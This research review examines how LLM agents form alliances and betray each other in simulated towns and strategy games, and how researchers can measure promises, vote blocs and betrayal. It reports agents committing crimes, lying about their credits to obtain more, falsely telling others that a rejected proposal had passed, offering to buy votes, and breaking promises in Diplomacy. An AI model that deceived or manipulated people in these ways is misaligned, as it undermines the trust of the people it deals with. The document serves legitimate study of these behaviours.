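The mixed town must have rejected more proposals, because if 55% of votes were in favour and turnout was similar for every proposal, at least a fifth of them missed the 70% threshold. The agents rejected or abandoned several plans to recruit new residents. They did approve one new resident, Lux, and wrote it a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. The agents also voted down a proposal that one of them, 37 hours later, told others had passed.

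Vote-buying seems to have played little part. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes, and in the other the recipient returned the payment.

### What changed in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents absorb the norms of those around them. They measure this by the share of each model's actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson.

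| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The blog post draws most attention to Claude, saying its agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". The paper counts three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. That agent's role was to take risks that others avoid, so this is very little evidence that Claude learned to commit crimes from its neighbours.

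The change in Grok's behaviour is much larger, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would show how much of the drop came from the roles. Retaliation may also explain some of the drop. If one Grok agent's punch tends to provoke another's, violence could escalate quickly among ten of them but might not among three with calmer neighbours, even if none of them had absorbed a norm.

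Lying followed a different pattern from crime. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent asked for credits by falsely claiming to have none. In the mixed town, Gemini agents told ten of the 12 confirmed lies and Claude agents told none. At the Claude town's rate, two Claude agents would have told three or four. By this measure, Claude agents were more honest in the mixed town, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

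Agents in the towns showed little sign of seeking out their own kind. Akkil and colleagues say the two Claude agents in the mixed town formed a joint research programme. Their main example is an article by one of the agents that cites four earlier papers, but the other Claude agent wrote only one of those. Copies of the same model also don't reliably get along. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash took turns fairly in So Long Sucker, but ten of them committed 683 crimes in a town of their own.

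A direct test would check whether agents running on the same model supported each other's proposals more often than agents on other models did. Emergence AI has released the voting records, so researchers could compare the result with random shuffles, as Del Giudice and colleagues did with their labels. But each role in the mixed town belonged to a single model, so if the two Claude agents voted alike, their roles as risk researcher and community anchor might be the reason. To rule that out, researchers would need to run the mixed town several times, with the models in different roles each time.

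## Do the alliances reflect strategic reasoning or habits from training?

Most of the alliances and betrayals described so far could come from either strategic reasoning or habits from training. Researchers can tell which only in situations where the two would lead to different actions.

### Three kinds of training prior

A **remembered case** is a game or historical event described in the model's training data, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Flemish coalition of 2019.

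A **role script** is a pattern in how certain people or states behave, such as Denmark siding with Canada or a nuclear power talking about resolve. A script can guide an agent even in a fictional crisis.

A **post-training disposition** is a tendency that developers have reinforced, such as agreeableness, caution or reluctance to break a promise. The model may show it in any role.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of memory, role scripts and dispositions. A newly invented game leaves the model with no case to remember, and neutral names give it less of a role script to follow. Comparing the model with its base version, which has had no post-training, can reveal a disposition that came from post-training.

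### Five tests

| What researchers change | If the agent reasons strategically | If a training prior decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, with the same wording | It switches when another action becomes better | It acts as before |
| Wording, with the same payoffs | It acts as before | A remembered case or script may change its action, but a disposition may not |
| Names of players and countries | It acts as before | A remembered case or script loses much of its effect |
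| Opponents | It adapts to how they are likely to act | It treats them all alike or follows one fixed rule, such as copying their last move |
| The last round | Betrayal moves with it | Betrayal comes at the usual point in the story, or never |

An agent that always keeps its word will act the same when the wording or names change, so those two tests can't establish reasoning by themselves. In the payoff test, an agent that is trying to reason may still ignore the new payoffs because it can't do the arithmetic, so researchers also need to check that it understands the payoffs.

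### One alliance under two tests

Suppose two agents, A and B, have promised not to attack each other, and the game ends after this round. If both keep the promise, each gets 6 points. If only one attacks, it gets 8 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will keep its promise. Keeping the promise is then worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points to A on average, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

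For the payoff test, researchers change the 8 to a 5 and leave the rest of the text alone. Attacking is now worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 points, so A does better by keeping its promise. For the wording test, they restore the 8, which makes attacking worth 6.8 points again, but describe A and B as two firms that have agreed not to take each other's customers, rather than as two states with a pact.

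The table shows how often four imaginary agents might keep the promise.

| Agent | States, gain of 8 | States, gain of 5 | Firms, gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about payoffs | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Is disposed to keep promises | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Follows scripts for states and firms | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Has a prior but also responds to payoffs | 38% | 87% | 18% |

Researchers should also ask A how likely B is to keep its word. With a gain of 5, keeping the promise is better for A only if it thinks that chance is above two thirds. An agent that attacks in this version may therefore distrust its partner rather than be indifferent to the payoffs.

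### How real agents respond to payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change what a strategic agent does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents learn how similar their co-player is to them. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change their choices. When the researchers raised the benefit a cooperator gives its co-player, without raising what the cooperator gives up, agents began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity.

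A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gives the other 2, and the other makes the same choice with probability *s*. An agent that treats its own choice as a sign of the other's expects 2*s* − 1 points from cooperating and 2(1 − *s*) from defecting, so it cooperates if *s* is above 0.75. If the benefit rises to 4 points, the threshold falls to 0.625. Tripling both original amounts leaves it at 0.75. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect in every case, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. So the results suggest that the agents respond to incentives, but not that they reason as standard game theory recommends.

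*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scale does matter, so agents don't pass this test reliably.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested two versions of a game in which four agents, running on older open-weight models, put tokens into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 in one version and by 4 in the other. If the players split the pot equally, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token in the first version and the whole token in the second. Strategic agents should therefore contribute more in the second version, but the contribution rate rose only from 48% to 55%. When the agents could also send messages, it rose from 71% to 100%. The agents could punish each other, which gave them some reason to contribute even at a loss, but the small response without messages is hard to explain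 as careful reasoning.

### The case for reasoning

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne (who also ran the simulated nuclear crises) and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue in detail that models do reason strategically. They held seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as our first example of two allies. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

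Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. One classic strategy, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Grim Trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. Every player played every other player in each of five phases, and high-scoring strategies could gain copies for the next phase. Before each move, a model read the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and the moves so far. It then wrote a short reason and chose whether to cooperate or defect.

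As we saw, loyalty can then be worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated in three of the tournaments.

| Chance of ending after each round | Can loyalty pay? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | No | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The collapse in Gemini's cooperation in the last row is the study's best evidence for reasoning. Gemini can't just have been copying opponents that defected. Matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, made before Gemini had seen its opponent act. GPT-4o mini had the same information but cooperated more than ever, and it had died out by the third phase.

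Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all the models are now old. The rules also made survival easy, yet they treat the models' survival in most tournaments as a sign of ability. The program multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded. A strategy with two copies lost one only if it scored at least about 13% below average. In one tournament no strategy gained or lost a copy, so even the player that moved at random survived.

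### Do their three arguments hold up?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models couldn't have memorised the right moves, because matches end at random, some opponents act at random, and no published tournament included these models. This rules out recalling a particular match, but a model could still have learned the general lessons of the literature in training, which are to cooperate first, retaliate, and defect near the end of the game. One of Gemini's written reasons names Tit for Tat and mentions its past success.

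Changing the payoffs would be a better test. Suppose matches still have a 75% chance of ending after each round, but mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5 points instead of 3. Against Grim Trigger, always cooperating then scores an average of 4.5/0.75 = 6 points, compared with about 5.33 for always defecting. An agent that knows it is facing Grim Trigger and does this calculation should cooperate, whereas one that remembers only that short games call for defection will defect.

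Their second argument is that the models have distinctive styles although they presumably read the same literature. Gemini rarely forgives, while Claude 3 Haiku, which played in one tournament, cooperated again after 63% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it. This is evidence against simple recitation, but we would also expect distinctive styles if each company's post-training produced a different disposition. Two good reasoners with the same goal and information may still play differently, for example because they expect different moves from their opponents. But GPT-4o mini kept its cooperative style when the incentives no longer favored cooperation, which suggests a habit from training. Gemini's style is evidence of strategic reasoning only because it changed with the incentives.

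The same caution applies when models adapt to their opponents. Gemini cooperated most, 92.5% of the time, in the tournament where most of its opponents were other language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the model realised it wasn't facing simple programs. However, Tit for Tat, itself a simple program, also cooperates more when its opponents do.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many steps ahead six models from 2024 reason about an opponent. Level 0 is random play, and level 1 is the best response to random play. The models averaged between 0.66 and 1.13 on one version of the scale, and showing them past rounds raised all six averages. Each model's play changed only slightly from one opponent to another. *CHBench* presents this consistency as a strength, but an agent that reasons about its opponents should adapt its play to each one if it can see how they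 behave.

The third argument rests on the reasons the models wrote for their moves. Two language models labelled about a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons. Gemini considered the length of the game in about 95% of its labelled reasons, and GPT-4o mini in about 76%. After an opponent defected, GPT-4o mini retaliated 76% of the time if its reason discussed the opponent's likely strategy, and never if it didn't. But a model that is about to retaliate has more cause to discuss its opponent, so this link could appear even if the text had no effect on the move.

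The models' mistakes are better evidence of whether their stated reasons affect their choices. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in only one of the 146 labelled moves in which it considered the game's length, and in that one it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds. The error probably led it to cooperate, although this is a single example. GPT-4o mini correctly noted the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust, so a model can mention the relevant fact without basing its choice on it. Researchers could test the connection by replacing the correct length with "four rounds" in Gemini's other reasons and letting it choose again.

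### Good estimates, poor choices

The strongest evidence against reliable strategic reasoning comes from studying the models' internals. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on three types of game. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent that picks A with a fixed but hidden probability. The model reads the payoffs and all past moves, then answers with one letter and no written reasoning.

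A model represents the text of its prompt as long lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the numbers for the prompt's last word in thousands of games. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the opponent's hidden probability from these numbers, and tested it on games they had held back. They call this estimate the model's internal belief, though they don't mean belief in the philosophical sense. They also asked each model to state its own estimate in words.

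Across the games, the internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden facts tested. But the formula, rather than the model, could have worked out those facts. A linear formula fitted to the raw moves and payoffs did almost as well at estimating the opponent's probability, which takes little more than counting. It did no better than chance at working out the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model must have worked out much of that itself.

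Yet the models used this information badly. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. Choosing the best response to its own internal estimate would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

Sobotka and colleagues also report that acting on the internal estimate would have brought a higher payoff in about 95% of games. This figure overstates the failure because they compared the best action with the model's whole set of probabilities, so a model that gives the worse action even a 1% chance counts as falling short. But their conclusion also held when they counted only the model's most likely action.

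The models also have trouble when they don't need an estimate. In about half of all games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so the model only has to compare two pairs of numbers. The models fell short in about 95% of games, so they must have fallen short in most of these easy ones too.

Part of the cause is a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference remained when B was listed first. The incentives don't favour either letter, so this is a clear example of a training prior, though not one of the three kinds above.

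Internal estimates did have some influence on the models' choices. When Sobotka and colleagues altered a model's internal numbers to suggest a different opponent in the simplest game, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. They also tested base versions of two smaller Qwen models. Their internal estimates were also mostly more accurate than their stated ones, so post-training is probably not the main cause of that gap. This test didn't cover the base models' choices.

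How estimates change over time also matters for alliances. By round 10 of the simplest game, the link between a model's updates and the ideal ones was less than half as strong as at the start. An agent that updates too little might keep trusting an ally that has begun to cheat.

Newer models do better. Sobotka and colleagues had no access to the internal numbers of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they relied on the estimates the models stated. GPT-5.4 mini, the only one of the three included in the payoff comparison, would have gained by acting on its own estimate in only 8.5% of trials in two-action games, but in 28.1% in three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing first, which mostly removed the preference for a letter and slowed the decline in updating.

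Most agents in the alliance simulations also write before they act. The results for the older models therefore show how poorly a model may choose without written reasoning, but they do not show that a written plan has no effect.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves a more optimistic result about infinitely repeated games. If agents learn to predict their opponents and eventually respond almost optimally to those predictions, then under some further conditions they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Sobotka and colleagues found weaknesses in both prediction and response. Even for agents with both abilities, we can't infer from the theorem whether an alliance will last, because constant betrayal can also be an equilibrium.

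### The same payoffs in a different story

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) combines published results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in four games. It conservatively estimates that describing the choice as sharing between friends rather than as a business decision raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, even though the payoffs were the same. This is a large effect, but these models are several generations old.

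*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested newer models and found a similar pattern. Adding numerical payoffs to a realistic story made models more self-interested. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, models defected, which is the equilibrium action, 91% of the time on average. The numbers may have made it easier to reason about the incentives. But a bare table of payoffs also looks like a textbook exercise, so the models may have been repeating the textbook answer.

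Role descriptions can have an even stronger effect than stories. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small and mid-sized open-weight models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 scenarios, the payoffs favoured a "tragedy" in which the factory pollutes, the government doesn't regulate, the activist doesn't campaign and the citizen buys the cheap product. In the other 41, the payoffs favoured the green choice for everyone.

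The agents almost never reached the tragedy when they had descriptions of their characters' motives, even when they could see every payoff. One activist that campaigns regardless of the payoffs is enough to prevent the tragedy, so this result doesn't show that all four agents ignored them. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached the tragedy in 65% to 90% of cases. The Llama and Mistral models still didn't reach it.

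In the green scenarios, removing the role cut the larger Qwen model's success in reaching an equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. An agent that followed the payoffs should have succeeded in both kinds of scenario, so the results without the role don't show that Qwen reasons well. Qwen may have misread a table with 64 payoffs, or the instruction to act strategically may have replaced an environmental script with a selfish one.

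### Do agents recognise the experiment?

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* tests how easily models recall known experiments. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the instructions from 576 studies and tried to identify what each study was testing. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall, about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, and about 54% for negotiations. An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect the choice of studies.

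One of the audit's reproductions gives some evidence that models recognize an experiment while playing, as well as when asked to identify it. Groups of three agents decided who was a friend and who was an enemy. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, such relationships tend towards stable, "balanced" patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the agents could read a list of everyone's relationships, they often cited Heider in their private reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups were balanced. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%.

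The audit interprets the agents as acting out a theory they recognised, but a 60.7% rate of balance is weak support for this. A group also counted as balanced if all three were friends or all three were enemies. If relationships are mutual, five of the eight possible patterns in each group are balanced, so random choices would produce balance 62.5% of the time.

If the three relationships were independent and equally likely to be friendly, the balanced share would be at least about 56% by chance, whatever that likelihood was. The lower figure is below this minimum, so the agents must have favoured unbalanced patterns. The audit describes agents who noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both. This looks like agreeableness from post-training, though it may also be good strategy when nothing forces an agent to choose a side. In politics, it would produce overlapping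 friendships instead of opposing camps.

### What the tests imply for the other simulations

Few of the earlier results come from a clean test, but three favour reasoning at least in part. Chupilkin's agents always went to war when they knew which round was last, though recalling a textbook argument would lead to the same behaviour. Chen's more capable models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. In *When Agents Lie*, agents planned nearly all their deviations in the two games where one action always had the higher payoff, though each game also had its own story, which may have affected the result.

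Other results suggest habits from training, or at least sensitivity to wording. Guo, Wu and Yiu's agents formed groups even when each would have earned more alone. New instructions made Mistral Small far more aggressive in Diplomacy under the same rules, although the instructions also included tactical advice. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents chose sides based on false labels, but they may have been using the labels to coordinate.

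At least four results remain ambiguous:

- o3's lead over Kimi K2 in Diplomacy seemed to grow without talk, but removing messages also changes what agents can learn about each other. In a game studied by Madmoun and Lahlou, where cooperation pays only if others cooperate too, letting a mixed group send one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.
- The coercion framing in the Greenland simulation changed the wording, but it also gave agents a reason to expect a threat.
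- Jurors in Agent Island who voted for their own provider's models may have shared a taste in arguments or repaid earlier allies.
- Gemini's copies took turns in So Long Sucker, either because they judged each other to be equals or because they had the same habits.

### How both explanations can be true

A prior may determine what an agent does by default, while reasoning determines when it departs from that default. The fourth imaginary agent in our alliance game works this way. Its chance of keeping the promise depends on a score:

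score = default + expected points from keeping − expected points from attacking

The chance that the agent keeps its promise is 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance. Suppose the agent's default is 1.5 when it plays a state with a pact. With a gain of 8, the score is 1.5 + 4.8 − 6.8 = −0.5, so it keeps the promise 38% of the time. With a gain of 5, the score is 1.5 + 4.8 − 4.4 = 1.9, so it keeps the promise 87% of the time. If the agent's default for firms is only 0.5, it keeps the promise 18% of the time with a gain of 8.

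Changing the payoffs moves this agent's score by 2.4 and changing the wording moves it by 1, so the payoffs matter more in this game. Measuring both effects is more informative than deciding whether the agent "really" reasons.

GPT-4o mini seems to have had a strong tendency to cooperate by default. In the sample labelled for Payne and Alloui-Cros, it cooperated every time the reason it gave didn't discuss the opponent's strategy, and somewhat less often when the reason did. They also describe cooperation as its default and say that thinking about the opponent weakens it.

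Researchers can also create a default on purpose. Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents written lessons from earlier games, most of them short games in which defection was the rational choice. In a longer game where cooperation could earn more, these agents earned an average of 153.6 tokens, while agents that had played the same earlier games but received neutral advice earned 251.1. Many of the agents given the lessons wrote that betrayal was inevitable. The lessons came from the prompt, not from training, but the result shows how a lesson from one game can outweigh the incentives of another.

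### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine the changes instead of making them one at a time. Researchers would invent a game with two sets of payoffs that have different best actions, then present each set in two stories, and each story with two sets of names, for eight versions in all. Before each choice, the agent would state how likely its ally is to keep its word and which action would bring more points. The researchers would also vary the opponents and the last round, and repeat the experiment with a base model where one is available.

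The evidence for strategic reasoning would be decisive if the agent kept its promise when its own estimates favored loyalty, broke it when they favored betrayal, and did so in every story. Some versions should have payoffs that make the familiar textbook answer wrong. The evidence for a disposition from training would be decisive if the agent correctly identified the action with the higher payoff but still chose the one that fit the story or its usual manner. An agent that understands the payoffs but keeps its promise because it values honesty more than points would also count as having such a disposition, even though its choice may be deliberate.

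Researchers need nearly 400 games per version to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points when agents keep about half their promises. Some models are also so erratic that a single choice is poor evidence of either a strategy or a habit. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small open-weight models changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time on average, more often than if they had tossed a coin. When they exchanged one sentence before the game, they did so only 18.9% of the time.

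## How reliably can alliances and betrayals be measured from the records?

A game engine records every vote and order exactly, but researchers have to infer alliances from votes that coincide or messages that sound like promises, and either inference can be wrong.

### Do two agents agree more often than chance?

Suppose two agents each vote yes on 90% of proposals. If they vote independently, both vote yes 81% of the time and both vote no 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of proposals by chance. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

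kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agents agree on 85% of proposals, when 82% is expected by chance, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. For two agents that each vote yes half the time, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. In the Claude town of *Emergence World*, where 98% of votes were in favour, two typical agents would agree 96% of the time by chance, so a bloc would be very hard to detect. The number of votes also matters, because over 100 proposals, 85 agreements instead of the expected 82 could easily occur by chance.

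Kappa uses only each agent's overall voting rate, so it can be high when agents merely share tastes. Suppose two agents each vote yes on 90% of popular proposals and 10% of unpopular ones, and half the proposals are popular. Each agent votes yes half the time overall, so the formula gives a chance agreement of 50%. But even if they vote independently on each proposal, they will agree on 82% of them, and kappa will be 0.64. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating chance agreement separately for each kind of proposal, or by comparing the pair with other pairs that voted on the same proposals.

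Two agents may also vote alike because they share a preference that the others lack, such as one for research projects. To separate this from coordination, researchers could ask every agent for a private vote before the agents talk, then compare it with the final vote. This comparison is informative when the two agents disagreed at first. If one then moves to the other's side much more often than it moves towards anyone else, something in their relationship or conversation is linking their votes. If it does so even when the other gives no reasons, loyalty is a better explanation than persuasion.

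Another option is to delete the pair's messages and replay the vote, but votes can change on a replay even if nobody edits anything. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Werewolf, a game in which two hidden werewolves try to outlast five other players. The study took 30 games between DeepSeek agents and replayed each day from a state saved at its start. With no rewriting, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. If deleting a pair's messages changed 20% of votes, only about 5 percentage points might be due to the deletion.

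### Finding agreements in messages

Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, try to detect coalitions in Diplomacy from the players' messages to each other. They define an agreement as a pair of orders, one for a unit of each player, and allow a player to have agreements with several others at once. However, a general promise not to attack doesn't fit this definition because it doesn't specify any orders.

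GPT-4o first reads the private conversation between two players and lists the places they mention. A component of Cicero that predicts human players' orders then estimates what each unit will do, once without the conversation and once with it. Suppose the estimated chance that an Italian fleet will sail to the eastern Mediterranean rises from 20% to 80% with Italy's conversation with Austria included. If the two players mentioned that sea, a simple classifier will probably record an agreement about the fleet.

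Kulkarni and colleagues hand-labelled five games between humans to test this. Agreements were rare, covering 444 of 16,962 combinations of a turn, a pair of players and a unit, or 2.6%. A detector that never reported an agreement would be right more than 97% of the time. Precision (the share of reported agreements that are real) and recall (the share of real agreements that the detector finds) are more useful than accuracy.

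| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 real agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.26 | 0.47 | 134 |
| Classifier alone | 0.43 | 0.45 | 60 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.48 | 28 |

The combined method is clearly the best of the three, but it misses about half of all agreements. That estimate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because it is based on a fifth of the labelled data, which contains only about 90 real agreements.

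Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the combined method on the rest of their 140 games. It found 11,008 agreements, and players made the agreed move in 8,344 of them, or 76%. False alarms make this an unreliable measure of how often people keep their word. With a precision of 0.63, about 4,000 of the 11,008 would be false alarms, and each counts as kept if the player happens to make the predicted move. If that happened in half of the false alarms, players kept 91% of their real agreements, but if it happened in 90% of them, players kept only 67%.

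A second stage predicts which agreements will hold. It multiplies the agreement's value to each player by that player's estimate of the chance that the other will keep it. The resulting score ranked an agreement above every alternative the researchers generated in 74% of cases where the players kept it and 26% of cases where they broke it. A simpler score based only on the value of the position hardly separated the two groups. The incentives on the board and the conversation together therefore help a good deal in predicting whether an agreement will last, at least between humans.

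All of this relies on a detector that learned from human messages. Language models write differently, with less hedging and humour, so the detector might be more or less accurate in games between agents. Researchers could check this with Duffy and colleagues' software, which makes each agent summarize what it agreed to. An agreement that appears in both agents' notes is very likely to be real, and the detector should find it.

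### Does tone give a betrayal away?

Another approach is to look for signs of betrayal in how players write. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online Diplomacy games between humans. They counted two players as friends if the two repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons, and as betrayer and victim if one then attacked the other and the hostility continued. They compared each betrayal with a friendship of similar length that lasted. Their definition of betrayal doesn't require a promise, so some of the attacks may not be betrayals in our sense.

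Before the break, future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships. Future victims talked more about plans than their betrayers did. As the attack approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite.

These signals are too weak to give much warning. A classifier that used them correctly predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31 for identifying the last season before the break, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season as the last. The victims did no better than chance, partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. A player who saw an attack coming would have ended the friendship first, which would have removed the case from the data.

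There is little reason to assume that models show the same signs. In people, the signs may come from discomfort or overcompensation, which a model may not have, although it could imitate human betrayers from its training text. In the Werewolf games of Li and colleagues, 88% of the remarks that could have been softened were blunt. The share was between 86% and 89% for every role, so bluntness did not distinguish the werewolves, who have to deceive the others. Rewriting a player's messages to be more or less polite barely changed how much the others trusted it. However, the study used only one model and compared players with different hidden roles rather than following the same two allies over time.

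Duffy and colleagues provide some evidence that tone follows relationships between models. They used a separate program to score the aggression in four models' Diplomacy messages. For three of the models, average aggression rose as relationships worsened, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. But relationships tend to worsen during a game anyway, so anything else that grew over the same period would also correlate strongly with them. To help detect betrayal, the tone would have to change before the attack, while the victim still thinks of the attacker as an ally.

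Researchers could test this by repeating the 2015 comparison with games between models. They would need a different definition of friendship, because models rarely manage to support each other's units. Agreements that appear in both agents' notes would again be a good substitute. Another option is to ignore tone and look at incentives. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector for Diplomacy that does this, and compares it with a language model that looks for suspicious messages.

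### Who leads a coalition?

Votes can also show which agents have influence. *Who's the Impostor?*, by Fu, describes the Impostor Game, in which three of four agents receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one. The agents describe their words, then vote on who the impostor is. Arrows drawn from each voter to the agent it votes for form a network, and an agent's position in this network is its centrality. Fu found that more central agents had higher "coalition efficiency" across 90,720 games between nine models, with a correlation of about 0.87.

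This measure doesn't need a judge to read the messages, but it is hard to interpret as influence. The three agents with the same word have similar evidence, so they may all vote for the impostor because each worked out the answer independently. If centrality and efficiency are calculated from the same votes, that overlap may also account for part of their correlation. And if each model counts as one data point, the large number of games makes the correlation look more precise than it is. With nine points, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.97. Calculating centrality from half of the games and efficiency from the other half would at least remove the effect of using the same votes for both.

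He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, use the order of events instead. In two elimination games played by ten mostly small or older models, they looked for speeches that called on others to vote against a named player. After such a call, 65% of the other players' votes went to that player, compared with 24% by chance. This is better evidence of influence because the call comes before the votes, but the speaker may have named someone who was already unpopular. Researchers could measure how much difference the call made by replaying the vote both with and without it.

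### What a judge's errors do to the results

Promises are harder to measure than votes because someone has to decide whether a message contains one. The broken-promise rates for Diplomacy, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, depend on GPT-4o's judgments. When France made several possible promises, the procedure kept only the one GPT-4o was most confident about, so the rates may not apply to vaguer promises.

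Duffy and colleagues checked the judge by running GPT-4o at three temperatures on 50 messages. The three versions agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. These figures imply a chance agreement of 68%, which we would expect if a judge gave one answer, yes or no, about 80% of the time. More importantly, three versions of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement measures consistency and is weak evidence of accuracy. The same is true of the repeated labels in the clause tracing of the Flemish talks. Because the check used messages, it probably tested whether the judge could spot a promise, not whether it could tell that France had kept one.

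To see how much errors could matter, suppose the judge correctly recognises 84% of broken promises and 84% of kept ones. This is purely an illustration, since agreement between judges doesn't tell us either figure. If the true share of broken promises is *t*, the judge will report

0.84*t* + 0.16(1 − *t*)

A model that kept every promise would then appear to break 16% of them, and a reported 35% means that *t* is (0.35 − 0.16)/0.68, or about 28%. The reported 51% for Kimi K2 hardly changes, so correcting for these errors widens the gap between the two models from 16 points to about 24.

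Errors can also create a false difference between models if the judge misclassifies one model's promises more often. Suppose Gemini and Kimi K2 both break 40% of their promises, and the judge recognises 84% of each model's breaches. Suppose it also mistakes 5% of Gemini's kept promises for broken ones, but 25% of Kimi K2's, perhaps because Kimi K2 proposes more joint attacks that nobody accepts. The judge would then report that Gemini broke 37% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 49%, a gap almost as large as the one in the real study. To rule this out, people would have to label a sample of promises from each model.

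He and colleagues did more to check their labels. Two language models and a set of fixed sentence patterns gave rates of kept declarations within 2 points of each other. They also read 40 of the labels that the patterns had missed and confirmed 34.

Their results show that the rate of kept promises also needs to be corrected for chance. After declaring an alliance, GPT-5-mini avoided voting against its ally in 98% of 322 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 83% of 23 cases. But a player who votes at random will spare any particular opponent 80% of the time with six players left, and 67% with four. GPT-5-mini's rate is therefore clear evidence of loyalty, but GPT-4o's is hardly any evidence of it.

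Researchers can reduce the need for a judge by counting only promises that state a number. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents contribute tokens to a group. Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them. Such promises are much easier to check, but counting only these leaves out less precise signals of cooperation, such as Grok's 657 "all-in" messages.

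### How many games are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, a difference between two models could be due to chance. Researchers need about 150 independent promises per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 51% at the usual 5% significance level.

However, promises in the same game aren't independent. If France decides to attack Italy, it may break several promises at once, and a bad start may leave it unable to keep any. Suppose, again for illustration, that each game contains 20 promises and the correlation between promises in the same game is 0.2. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, to 720 promises, or 36 games, per model.

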